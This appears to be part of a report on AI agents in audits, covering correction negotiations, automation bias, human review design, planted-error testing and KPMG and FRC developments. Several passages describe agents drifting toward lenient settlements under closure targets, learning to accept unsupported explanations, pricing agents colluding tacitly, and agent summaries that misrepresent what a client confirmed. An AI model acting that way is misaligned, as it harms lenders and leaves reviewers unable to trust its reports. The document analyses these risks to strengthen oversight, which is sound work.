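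A finance team facing a £0.5 million correction can look for errors in the other direction, such as costs entered twice, and ask the auditor to set one against the other. Client agents could make this old tactic much easier, because an agent can search the whole ledger in minutes for errors that help the client and ignore the rest. Under AS 2810, an auditor who receives such offsetting entries should find out why nobody identified the errors earlier and consider what this implies about managers' integrity. Under ISA 450, a material overstatement of sales remains material even if an equal overstatement of costs leaves profit unchanged. The client should therefore instruct its agent to report every error it finds, whichever way it affects profit.

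### From query to decision

The agents can do a good deal of the work in this dispute without ever offering each other a figure.

| Step | Client's agent | Auditor's agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Sends payment records, letters and the company's calculation | Collects bank records and information on hotel sales | The audit manager approves the requests |
| Calculate | Reruns the company's calculation with the assumptions the auditor asks about | Drafts a range, with a record behind each end | The audit team decides on the range |
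| Measure | No part | Calculates the gap and adds it to the list of errors | The audit manager checks the list and the total |
| Request a correction | Passes the request to the finance director | Drafts the request | The audit manager sends it, and the finance director decides whether to accept |
| Handle a refusal | Sends the finance director's reasons in her own words | Sets each reason beside the records that bear on it | The partner tells the board, judges what remains and decides on the opinion |

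"Calculate" is the step where the agents could save the most time. The auditor might want to know what the company's figure would be if the hotel chain paid 60p, 45p or 30p, and the agents can produce all three answers in a morning. ISA 540 lets the auditor develop a range for just the doubtful part of an estimate, so nobody has to recalculate the whole £1.2 million. PCAOB's *Audit Focus*, a staff guide, describes other approaches, such as comparing the estimate with what happened after the year end. For example, an agent could check the oven maker's bank account every morning for a payment from the chain until the partner signs.

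The auditor's agent shouldn't improve the company's calculation, because the auditor would then be checking its own work. The finance director can ask what evidence would change the auditor's mind, but she has to find that evidence and choose the figure herself.

If the company refuses to move from £1.5 million, uncorrected errors total £0.8 million, which is above the £0.5 million threshold. The accounts are then materially misstated, and the partner can't give them a clean opinion. That prospect gives the auditor most of its bargaining power.

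### How people negotiate corrections

Auditors and finance chiefs bargain over disputed figures, but much of this happens in private and leaves no public record, according to *Negotiations over Accounting Issues*. The study used questionnaires that asked audit partners and finance chiefs to recall past negotiations. Agents' logs could eventually give regulators a much better record, if firms keep them.

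Existing research describes the relationship between auditor and client as commercial as well as technical. McCracken, Salterio and Gibbins found that the audit partner is always the "relationship manager", whose job includes keeping the client's managers "happy". Audit firms appeared to assign partners according to finance chiefs' preferences and to remove them from "poor" relationships, whatever the finance chief's reason for considering them poor. A partner who insists on £2.0 million therefore has some reason to worry about being replaced before next year's audit.

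*The effects of auditor rotation on client management's negotiation strategies* found that client managers were more willing to cooperate and compromise with an audit partner they knew than with a new one. Cooperation may get a correction into the accounts faster, but compromise could also mean settling on £1.75 million.

Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez (2007), in *Client Characteristics and the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors*, examined how the type of client affects the tactics auditors choose. One tactic is reciprocity, in which the auditor gives way on minor corrections so that the client will accept a significant one. This can persuade the client, but any minor error that isn't clearly trivial must still stay on the list of errors and count towards the total. An agent that learned the tactic from old correspondence would also need to learn not to delete those errors.

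### The Monash experiment

Godewatta, Phang and colleagues (2025) at Monash University in Australia tested whether financial executives negotiate differently when the auditor's evidence comes from AI. For *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, they recruited 100 executives from listed American companies. About 29% were chief financial officers, and the participants had almost 12 years' experience of annual audits on average.

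Each participant played the finance chief of TechWave, a fictional solar and wind company. TechWave had valued a patent assuming that sales of solar panels would grow by 10% a year. In an email, the audit partner argued for 7% and proposed reducing the patent's value, and the year's profit, by a further $8 million, about 14% of the company's net income.

About half the emails attributed the evidence to the audit firm's "proprietary artificial intelligence (AI) system", and the rest to the firm's valuation specialists. The evidence was otherwise identical. The researchers also varied what the executives expected after earlier talks with the auditors. Some expected a correction of $7 million to $9 million, so the $8 million was no surprise, while others expected $3 million to $5 million.

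To prepare for a meeting with the partner, the executives then stated the correction they would offer first, the one they hoped to achieve and the largest they would accept.

| Average, in $ millions | Expected, AI | Expected, specialists | Larger than expected, AI | Larger than expected, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | 4.95 | 3.30 | 3.68 | 4.34 |
| Goal | 6.06 | 4.50 | 4.53 | 5.19 |
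| Limit | 6.71 | 5.85 | 5.20 | 6.02 |
| Participants | 26 | 23 | 21 | 30 |

Executives conceded more to AI than to human specialists when the correction matched their expectations, but less when it was larger than expected. Those surprised by a larger correction rated the AI evidence 6.0 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 7.8 for the specialists. One of them wrote that "AI valuation is not a proven method".

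The first of these results is stronger. All three measures differed clearly when the correction was expected. After a surprise, the difference was clear only for the limit; it was borderline for the goal and could easily be due to chance for the first offer. These comparisons also used one-sided tests, which detect only a difference in the predicted direction and so make a positive result easier to get.

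The experiment has other limitations. Only 73 of the 100 participants correctly remembered whether the evidence came from AI or from specialists, although Godewatta and colleagues report similar results after excluding the other 27. The groups were small. Nobody negotiated, so the figures are only plans, and the real meeting might have ended at $8 million in every case. The experiment also involved no AI agent. An email from a human partner attributed the evidence to AI, and executives might react differently to an agent that could answer their questions.

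In all four groups, the finance chiefs' average limit was below the auditor's proposed $8 million, including among those who had expected a figure of about that size. The second group's goal of $4.5 million would have left $3.5 million uncorrected, about 6% of net income. Changing only the source of the evidence moved the average limit by more than $0.8 million.

The executives' expectations came from conversations during the audit, and an agent that writes to the client every day could shape such expectations without anyone intending it. Suppose the auditor's agent tells the oven maker in January that it foresees "only a minor adjustment" to customer debts. A request in March for a £0.5 million correction would be an unpleasant surprise, and the finance director might resist it more because it came from AI. The agent shouldn't say how large a correction is likely to be until the audit team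 has agreed on a range.

### A deal that suits both firms

Each side's interest in a good price partly protects it from a bad deal in a sale, but in an audit both firms can gain from the same wrong figure. Suppose it would cost the audit firm £15,000 in staff time to keep arguing until the oven maker accepts £2.0 million. If the audit firm settles at £1.75 million instead, there is a 1% chance that a regulator will later find the error and impose a £1 million penalty. The expected penalty is £10,000, so settling saves the audit firm £5,000 on average. The oven maker reports £250,000 more profit. The bank that lends against that profit bears the loss, and it has no agent in the negotiation.

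This can happen without either agent lying or planning anything, and without anyone giving an agent these sums. A target such as "clear all open points by 20 February" or a score for client satisfaction pushes the auditor's agent in the same direction. If the firm later adjusts its agent to repeat whatever closed queries fastest, the agent may learn to accept explanations that it should have referred to a person.

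A higher chance of discovery could prevent such a deal. In the example, doubling it to 2% would raise the expected penalty to £20,000, and settling would no longer pay. An agent that handles the same kind of dispute in thousands of audits might be easier to catch than thousands of partners, since an inspector could look for figures that repeatedly fall just below materiality.

The best-known evidence that software can harm outsiders this way comes from pricing. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which learning programs that set prices for competing sellers came to charge more than competitive prices, without communicating or being told to collude. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported similar behaviour among pricing agents built on language models. In both cases customers paid the higher prices. But those sellers were rivals that met repeatedly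 in a market, whereas an auditor and its client argue over evidence under rules that a regulator enforces. The results therefore show that the problem is possible, but not how common it would be in audits.

Bargaining experiments with language models also suggest a tendency to meet in the middle. Agents in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations divided the gains more evenly than theory predicts, and sellers' agents in Salesforce's car negotiations gave up terms for little in return. This tendency only costs a seller money, but it could lead an auditor's agent to settle on the £1.75 million.

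### Whether agents would apply the rules more evenly

The opposite argument starts from the same commercial pressure. An audit partner may worry about losing a client or a bonus, or just about an unpleasant meeting, but an agent has no career to protect. Once people have agreed that the range is £2.0 million to £2.6 million, software will correctly calculate the misstatement as £0.5 million every time, whether the client pays £40,000 or £4 million a year.

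American inspectors keep finding faults in how human auditors test estimates, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025). Some auditors failed to identify the significant assumptions behind the company's figure. An agent could list the assumptions in every estimate and flag any that nobody has tested. But the FRC (2026) told the international standard-setter that the revised ISA 540 had largely achieved its aims, including more scepticism about estimates.

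Agents could be especially useful for finding bias that can't be seen in any single figure. Suppose the oven maker concedes and sets aside exactly £2.0 million, which is at the end of the auditor's range that gives the highest profit, and two of its other estimates are also at the high-profit end of their ranges.

| Estimate | Auditor's range | Recorded | Best supported by the evidence | Effect on profit |
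|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer debts | £2.0m to £2.6m | £2.0m | £2.3m | +£0.3m |
| Warranty repairs | £3.0m to £3.4m | £3.0m | £3.2m | +£0.2m |
| Unsaleable stock | £1.0m to £1.3m | £1.0m | £1.15m | +£0.15m |

Each figure is reasonable, so none is a misstatement. Together they put profit £0.65 million above what the best-supported figures would give, which is more than materiality. AS 2810 requires the auditor to consider whether such a pattern indicates management bias, and whether that bias and the uncorrected errors together make the accounts materially wrong. The pattern may take several years to show. An agent can compare every estimate from the past ten years with its range, which a busy audit team may not have time to do.

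Direct evidence that agents resist commercial pressure better than audit partners do is harder to find. Godewatta and colleagues cite an experiment by Libby and Witz in which an audit firm's use of AI made jurors less troubled by apparent conflicts of interest. The experiment measured what jurors believed, not whether the AI resisted pressure. If the agent had been too lenient, the jurors' extra trust would make matters worse.

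Experiments also give reasons to doubt that agents are consistent. The same negotiating agent can reach different prices with the same opponent, and in the AuditFlow tests a single agent with tools was right less often than fixed checks that used no language model. These results are a reason to leave the subtraction, the running total and the comparison with materiality to ordinary software. The agent would still have to judge whether the phone call counts as evidence, and an insistent client would press it on that decision.

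A consistent agent can also repeat the same error across a firm's audits. If it is too generous about hotel chains, the error affects every client with a hotel among its customers, whereas one partner with the same fault would affect only a few audits.

People may also weaken a correction that the agent got right. Godewatta and colleagues describe a study by Commerford and colleagues in which auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence against the client's estimate came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The effect was strongest when the estimate used objective inputs, where AI should arguably be most trustworthy. So an agent might correctly report a £0.5 million misstatement, and the manager might ask for a correction of only £0.4 million.

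An audit firm could test for both problems with the hotel file. It would run its agent on the same records many times, changing only the size of the client's fee, the tone of its messages and whether the finance director threatens to change auditors. The low end of the range should stay at £2.0 million in every run. The firm could then give the same file to its own managers, crediting the range to AI in half the copies and to a specialist in the rest, and compare the corrections they request.

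## Keeping human review and sign-off meaningful

An audit manager opens the working paper on the oven maker's customer debts. The auditor's agent has written that the hotel chain's owner expects to pay 85p in the pound, that the oven maker has sent supporting records, and that its figure of £1.5 million is reasonable. The paper is neat and has an "Approve" button below it. The letter in which the chain's advisers offer 60p at best is the eleventh of 14 attachments.

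If the reviewer clicks the button, the file will show that a person reviewed the work, but not whether she opened the letter or could have refused.

### More than a signature

Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer could have changed the result. To do that, she needs five things, and a firm can look for evidence of each.

| What the reviewer needs | Evidence that she has it | Warning sign |
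|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | She has sent work back, and the deadline moved | Papers reach her the evening before the partner signs |
| Access to source records | She can open the advisers' letter herself | She sees only the agent's summary |
| Enough time | Her hours match the number and length of the files | She approves papers faster than anyone could read them |
| Competence | She has done the same test by hand | She can't say what would have made her refuse |
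| A record of what her decisions changed | The log has the figures before and after her review | Hundreds of approvals and no changes |

The last warning sign is ambiguous, since the agent may simply have made no mistakes. The firm needs another way to find out.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define this kind of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The phrase came from the debate over autonomous weapons. They argued that having a person somewhere in the process isn't enough, and proposed two conditions:

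- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for the results.

An auditor's agent fails the tracking condition if it closes the hotel query to meet a target even though the partner would have cared about the letter. It fails the tracing condition if the manager can't explain why it accepted 85p and the engineers who built it know nothing about bad debts.

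On this account, people can have meaningful control without approving every step. For example, software that reliably stops the agent from closing a query while a document remains unread keeps the agent's behavior in line with the partner's reasons, even when the partner isn't watching. But the account doesn't specify how much the responsible person has to understand, so a firm might claim to meet the tracing condition by making one well-trained partner responsible for thousands of exchanges.

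In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although the automation had helped to leave them unprepared.

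If an audit firm names the manager as reviewer but gives her no time to read, she can be blamed for mistakes even though her review checks very little. In City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*, Richard Moriarty, chief executive of the FRC, said the FRC's role is to regulate the people accountable for deploying, using and controlling algorithms, rather than the algorithms themselves. Those people should include whoever decided how many reviewers to hire. An inspector who finds that the manager missed the letter should ask how many other files she had that week.

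### Fifty-four seconds each

Suppose the two firms' agents have 2,000 exchanges a week and the audit team has 30 hours to review them:

time for each exchange = 30 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 2,000 = 54 seconds

That is too little time to read the advisers' letter. A proper review might take 15 minutes, and at that rate reviewing everything would take 500 hours a week, or 17 people spending 30 hours each.

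The team can instead look at everything briefly, pick the riskiest exchanges, or review a random share in depth. Suppose 2% of the exchanges (40 a week) contain an error, a 54-second look catches 10% of errors, and a 15-minute review catches 60%. Suppose also that the firm scores exchanges for risk, and 10% of the highest-scoring ones contain an error. These rates are invented, and a firm would have to measure its own.

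| How the team spends 30 hours | Exchanges reviewed | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, 54 seconds each | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| The 120 riskiest, 15 minutes each | 120 | 7.2 |
| A random 120, 15 minutes each | 120 | 1.4 |
| The 90 riskiest and a random 30 of the rest | 120 | 5.7 |

Reviewing by risk catches the most errors, but still misses about 33 of the 40. At this volume, human review can't be the main defence, however the 30 hours are used. Most of the errors have to be prevented, or caught by fixed checks and comparisons with outside records.

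Random review catches the fewest errors of the three, but it is the only one that gives a fair picture of the exchanges nobody would otherwise review. Suppose the firm scores risk by amount, while most errors are in small invoices from one warehouse. The 120 "riskiest" exchanges may then be no worse than average, and a team that reads only those will conclude that the agent is doing well. Random reviews would expose the problem, but slowly. Even if 120 random exchanges contain no errors, the firm can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2.5% of all exchanges are wrong, which could still mean nearly 50 errors a week.

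The mixed plan catches about one and a half fewer errors a week but provides an ongoing check on the risk scores, which seems a good trade. A brief look at everything is harder to justify. It may catch something glaring, such as a payroll file sent by mistake, but it also puts a person's name on 2,000 approvals a week that she had no time to consider.

The team can also review fewer exchanges. If 1,400 of the exchanges only settle dates and formats or confirm receipt, the agents can handle those within their mandates. Reviewers then have three minutes for each of the other 600.

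Working papers written with AI may take longer to review than people expect. In a study by Atlassian, which sells software for office teams, reviewers spent 62% more time on a business proposal when AI had polished it, yet they were 22% less likely to spot its first flaw and 15% less likely to spot its second. This is a company's own study, and its reviewers read a proposal rather than an audit working paper. But if audit reviews slowed down as much, a 15-minute review would take 24 minutes, and the team would get through 74 exchanges a week instead of 120.

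### Measuring review with planted errors

A firm can find out how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Airports do this with X-ray images of weapons. Suppose the firm plants 20 errors and the reviewers catch 12:

share caught = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the reviewers' catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 15 of 20 after a training course, the improvement could easily be due to chance. If they caught 120 of 200 errors, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%.

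The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they found 18 in the same files and their true catch rate is 60%, the files contained about 30, so they missed about 12. At the ends of the interval, the number missed could be as low as 4 or as high as 32.

These estimates are reliable only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so the firm should base them on mistakes its agents have made. Some should be omissions, such as a working paper that leaves out the advisers' letter. The firm should also count how often reviewers reject correct work, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before anyone relies on the file.

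Planting many errors at once makes reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a particular kind of object missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An audit manager who reads a hundred good papers in a row may likewise stop expecting a bad one. Planting two errors a week for ten weeks would raise the error rate much less than planting 20 in one afternoon, and they would take about half an hour a week to review.

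### How people check a machine's work

According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Missed problems are probably the greater danger in an audit, because a clean working paper gives the manager nothing to react to.

Experience helps reviewers catch an AI system's errors, but may not help enough. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

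People may be about as likely to follow bad advice from a colleague as from an AI. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy with or without the AI label.

The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) reports that an experiment with more than 1,200 managers also found little overall effect from the label. The managers had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents containing errors, which were finance or personnel documents according to the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. The researchers told some managers that a person had done the work, and others that an AI tool or an "AI employee" had. The same article reports that managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts caught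 substantially fewer mistakes when they thought an AI employee had done the work. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the drop as 18% without mentioning that it may apply only to this group. An audit firm could still take the easy precaution of not giving its agents names and job titles.

Whether reviewers correct an AI's error can also depend on the error's direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave more than 1,300 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade. The teachers corrected a grade that was too harsh less often if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had given it, but they corrected a grade that was too generous about equally often in both cases. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident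 with technology were the least likely to challenge the AI's harsh grade, so technical confidence is a poor way to choose reviewers.

If auditors also take strictness as a sign of competence, the audit manager may not question an agent that exaggerates a loss. The client won't always object either. Research described by the Wisconsin School of Business found that when evidence came from an AI system rather than a person, managers at companies that use AI accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation.

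The effort of rejecting work can also weaken review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. A firm encourages approval if approving a working paper takes one click and rejecting it takes a form with six boxes.

These results may overstate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in. Where experts did a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists' results don't fit that pattern, so an audit firm shouldn't count on its staff's expertise to prevent the bias.

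The most useful experiment on auditors concerned data tests rather than AI. These tests look for odd patterns in a company's figures, and auditors often inherit them from whoever had the job before. In North Carolina State University's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, 173 auditors saw a result that suggested possible fraud in a company's sales. Of those told they had developed the test themselves, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the client's managers. Only 26% did so if someone else had developed it. A memo explaining how the test was built raised that figure to 34%.

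If the three groups were similar in size, chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 54% to 26%, but on these percentages alone it could easily explain the rise to 34%. A manager who reviews an agent's work is always in the same position as the auditors who inherited a test. She should at least get a short note on how the agent ran the test and what it left out.

Auditors can also trust a machine too little. In the study by Commerford and colleagues, auditors proposed smaller corrections when the contrary evidence came from an AI system. Moone (2026), in *Study*, notes that experienced auditors who are unfamiliar with AI may be less inclined to accept its output. But Gies Business' *Study* (2025) reports that when a task was hard to predict, auditors relied more on algorithms that learn. Such tasks are often the ones where an agent most needs checking.

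A supervisor's attitude may help keep human review meaningful. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which a tool's apparent sophistication influenced auditors' conclusions. The effect disappeared when a supervisor had expressed concern that auditors weren't sensitive enough to signs of a misstatement.

Reviewers can also decide before they see the AI's answer, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing. It reduces over-reliance on the AI, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The manager would read the hotel chain's file, write down the loss she expects and only then open the agent's conclusion. This takes more time, so a firm could use it for the exchanges it reviews in depth.

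### Project Exponential

In 2026, KPMG ran a trial audit called Project Exponential, in which more than 100 AI agents reviewed the accounts of an unnamed mid-sized company in London's FTSE 250 index. KPMG's accountants carried out the normal audit at the same time, and the firm relied only on their audit.

According to The Irish Times, a team built the agents in four months. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented it, drafted conclusions and suggested next steps to one another. Two partners and a director worked on the trial with senior managers and junior staff, though KPMG wouldn't say how large the team was. The staff directed the agents and challenged their work, and a person had to step in when one agent failed to match regulations to the company's documents. A partner then signed off the trial audit.

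KPMG's Cath Burnet said the agents went much deeper than the regular team in several cases and sometimes asked better questions. KPMG plans to extend the project to up to 20 larger audits. PwC has also run several parallel audits.

Running the two audits side by side was a sensible way to start, because a mistake by the agents couldn't affect the real opinion. But it also meant that nobody outside KPMG depended on the partner's signature, so the signature is weak evidence of how well human review works. KPMG appears not to have published how many errors either team found or how many hours people spent checking.

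The next trials could provide better evidence if KPMG published both lists of errors. Suppose the accountants found 20 errors and the agents found 24, and 15 of these were the same. If the accountants were no more likely to find an error that the agents had found than one they had missed, the accounts contained about:

20 × 24 ÷ 15 = 32 errors

The two teams found 29 errors between them, so about three were missed by both. The true number missed would be higher if some errors were hard for both people and agents to find.

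### What the FRC expects

The FRC's guidance of March 2026 is meant mainly for the technical teams that build AI tools at audit firms. It divides the risks to audit quality into three kinds:

- Deficient output: the tool gets something wrong, for example by inventing a fact, leaving one out or distorting what a document means.
- Misuse of output: the tool works but an auditor misreads the result. If a tool lists the leases in a set of contracts, an auditor might take the list for a full summary and miss other obligations.
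- Non-compliant methodology: the tool works and the auditor uses it as instructed, but the firm's method doesn't meet auditing standards.

In the hotel case, an agent that leaves out the advisers' letter has produced deficient output. If the agent reports the letter but the manager reads "60p" as the expected payment instead of the best case, she has misused the output. If an owner's phone call counts as enough evidence under the firm's methodology, the methodology is at fault, and better review of each file won't fix it.

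The guidance then sets out four kinds of mitigation:

1. System design and development, such as splitting a task into steps and making the model cite a source for each claim.
2. Certification, in which the firm tests the tool on ordinary, unusual and deliberately ambiguous cases before auditors rely on it.
3. Staff education and governance, which covers training and rules on when and how to use the tool.
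4. Human review and oversight. Review means checking the final output. Oversight takes place at control points along the way, where a person may read an interim result or decide whether the system should go on.

A firm can do less of one if it does more of another, and the FRC's two worked examples show how much the balance can vary. In the first, an AI tool summarises board minutes and an auditor still reads the minutes. In the second, a tool scores contracts for risk and the auditor tests the ones with high scores. By default, nobody reviews the individual scores. The audit team checks only that the overall result fits what it knows about the company, and the tool can refer doubtful cases to a person.

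The FRC expects the firm to have good grounds for relying on an agent, but doesn't expect a person to check everything it does. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* says that the firm and the partner in charge keep full responsibility for audit quality. The contract example depends heavily on testing, because a tool that is confidently wrong won't refer the case to anyone. Random reviews of low-scoring contracts would also help.

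Some accountants wanted the FRC's AI guidance to cover human judgement in more depth. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by ICAEW, a British accountancy body, Daniel Clark said he was disappointed that automation bias was "buried in just a single paragraph". The guidance does mention the bias in several places, but mostly tells firms to make staff aware of it. It comes closest to a remedy when it suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view to compare with the tool's output. Ian Pay, also of ICAEW, said the guidance assumes teams of specialists that smaller firms don't have. Neither of the guidance's worked examples involves a client's agent.

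### Who should do routine testing

KPMG plans to take people out of routine tests such as payroll, expenses and cash. Thomas Mackenzie, its chief digital officer for audit, told Maurer that there would be "next to no human beings in that bubble". KPMG listed four areas of work in a briefing, and routine testing was the only one that would have no human team within two to three years. People would still assess risks, work on collecting data and review the tests.

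Deloitte is more cautious in public. Will Bible, who leads its digital products, told Maurer that audit quality ultimately depends on human judgement, scepticism and accountability. Maurer describes this stance as meant to reassure clients, and notes that Deloitte sponsors the newspaper section that ran his article. The two firms may differ less in practice than in tone, because both are building agents and keeping human review.

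There is a good case for KPMG's plan, because matching invoices is dull work that people do badly when tired, and software can check every item. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also allows it, provided the agents respond to what the partner cares about and someone understands them well enough to take responsibility for them. The plan's weak point is the final review, about which KPMG has given few details.

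Grant Thornton, a smaller rival of the Big Four, has warned that auditors who rely on AI could become complacent, as drivers do in partly automated cars. The firm's head of digital technology made the comparison in a Financial Times interview, according to the Greek news site ot.gr. A person who comes in only for the last stage, after a machine has done almost all of the job, may be unable to spot a basic error made at the start. The firm is testing cognitive forcing with its auditors. Its head of audit in Britain also warned that chasing faster and cheaper audits could start a race to the bottom. Grant Thornton has a commercial reason to say so, since mid-sized firms struggle to match what the Big Four spend on AI.

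A review at the last stage can miss errors made earlier. Suppose the oven maker's agent lists purchases from only two of the company's three systems. At the last stage, the audit manager sees 40 invoices that match 40 ledger entries, and checking them carefully won't reveal the missing system. She needed to check the list when it arrived. An audit firm should therefore put control points after the agents list the records, after they draw the sample, and before they write a conclusion. Maurer's account of the EY pilot doesn't mention any of these control points.

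### Losing the work that trained juniors

The person at a control point needs to be able to tell when a list looks wrong, and auditors have usually learned this by making such lists. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan that AI is first taking over the data-heavy tasks on which junior staff once trained, such as reconciliations and document review. Juniors will increasingly judge AI findings without having done the work themselves.

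Mackenzie said he would no longer hire a graduate to create working papers and wants one who can use AI to understand the papers' findings. He also said this doesn't necessarily mean hiring fewer juniors. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* reports that KPMG and PwC cut their graduate recruitment sharply last year, but doesn't show that AI was the reason.

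The evidence that automation erodes skill comes mostly from other professions. Rogelberg (2025), writing in Fortune, describes a study in which doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies found abnormalities at a lower rate once they no longer had it. Those doctors were already trained, but a junior auditor who starts with agents may never acquire the skill.

In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose experiments in which auditors either estimate loan losses themselves or have AI do it. One would measure junior auditors' motivation, and another would measure the quality of more senior auditors' judgment on a later task. They expect automation to reduce both, but their proposal contains no results.

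Moriarty is more optimistic. He told City AM that accountancy loses low-level tasks with every new technology and has to reinvent the parts that add value. Few auditors now add up columns by hand, and losing that task seems to have done no harm. But tracing a late delivery through three documents teaches a trainee much more about a business than adding up a column does. If losing that kind of work does harm, the effects would appear late, because a graduate usually needs more than ten years to become a partner. The FRC acknowledges in its guidance that firms could lose human expertise over time, but leaves the problem outside the guidance's scope.

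A firm could use its random reviews for training. A junior would redo the 30 exchanges chosen at random each week without seeing the agent's answers, and a manager would look at the cases where the junior and the agent disagree. At 45 minutes per exchange, this would take 22.5 hours of a junior's time a week. The junior would learn the work, and the firm would get a check on its agent that the agent's own conclusions hadn't influenced.

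### When each side reads only its own agent's summary

Human review is even weaker when people at both firms rely on summaries. After the exchange about the hotel chain, the client's agent might tell the finance director, "The auditor asked about the hotel debt. We supplied the records and there are no further questions." The auditor's agent might tell the audit manager, "The client confirms that it expects to recover 85%. We have received supporting records."

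Each summary is more or less true. But the finance director doesn't know that her company has "confirmed" anything, and the manager assumes the finance director gave the answer herself. Neither has read the advisers' letter, and each could reasonably suppose the other has. Although both have reviewed the exchange, no one at either firm can explain why the auditor accepted 85%.

The firms should therefore give both people the original messages and files, with the agents' summaries as a guide. The record should name the people who read each answer. Once a month, the manager and the finance director could also pick five exchanges and compare what their agents told them. If the summaries disagree about what the client said, the firms should recheck similar exchanges.

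Some matters need direct contact between people, whatever the agents report:

- The answer depends on what managers believe or intend, as it does with the hotel debt.
- The client withholds a record or refuses a correction.
- An explanation still conflicts with a source record after one round of questions.
- The auditor suspects fraud. The auditor should then speak to someone who is not involved and doesn't report to the suspect.
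- The partner is about to sign the opinion.

A conversation with the finance director is useful because the manager can ask a question that nobody prepared for, and the director has to answer it herself. For example, the manager could ask what the chain's advisers are offering and then compare the answer with the letter. Auditors shouldn't expect to catch a liar by watching his face. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.
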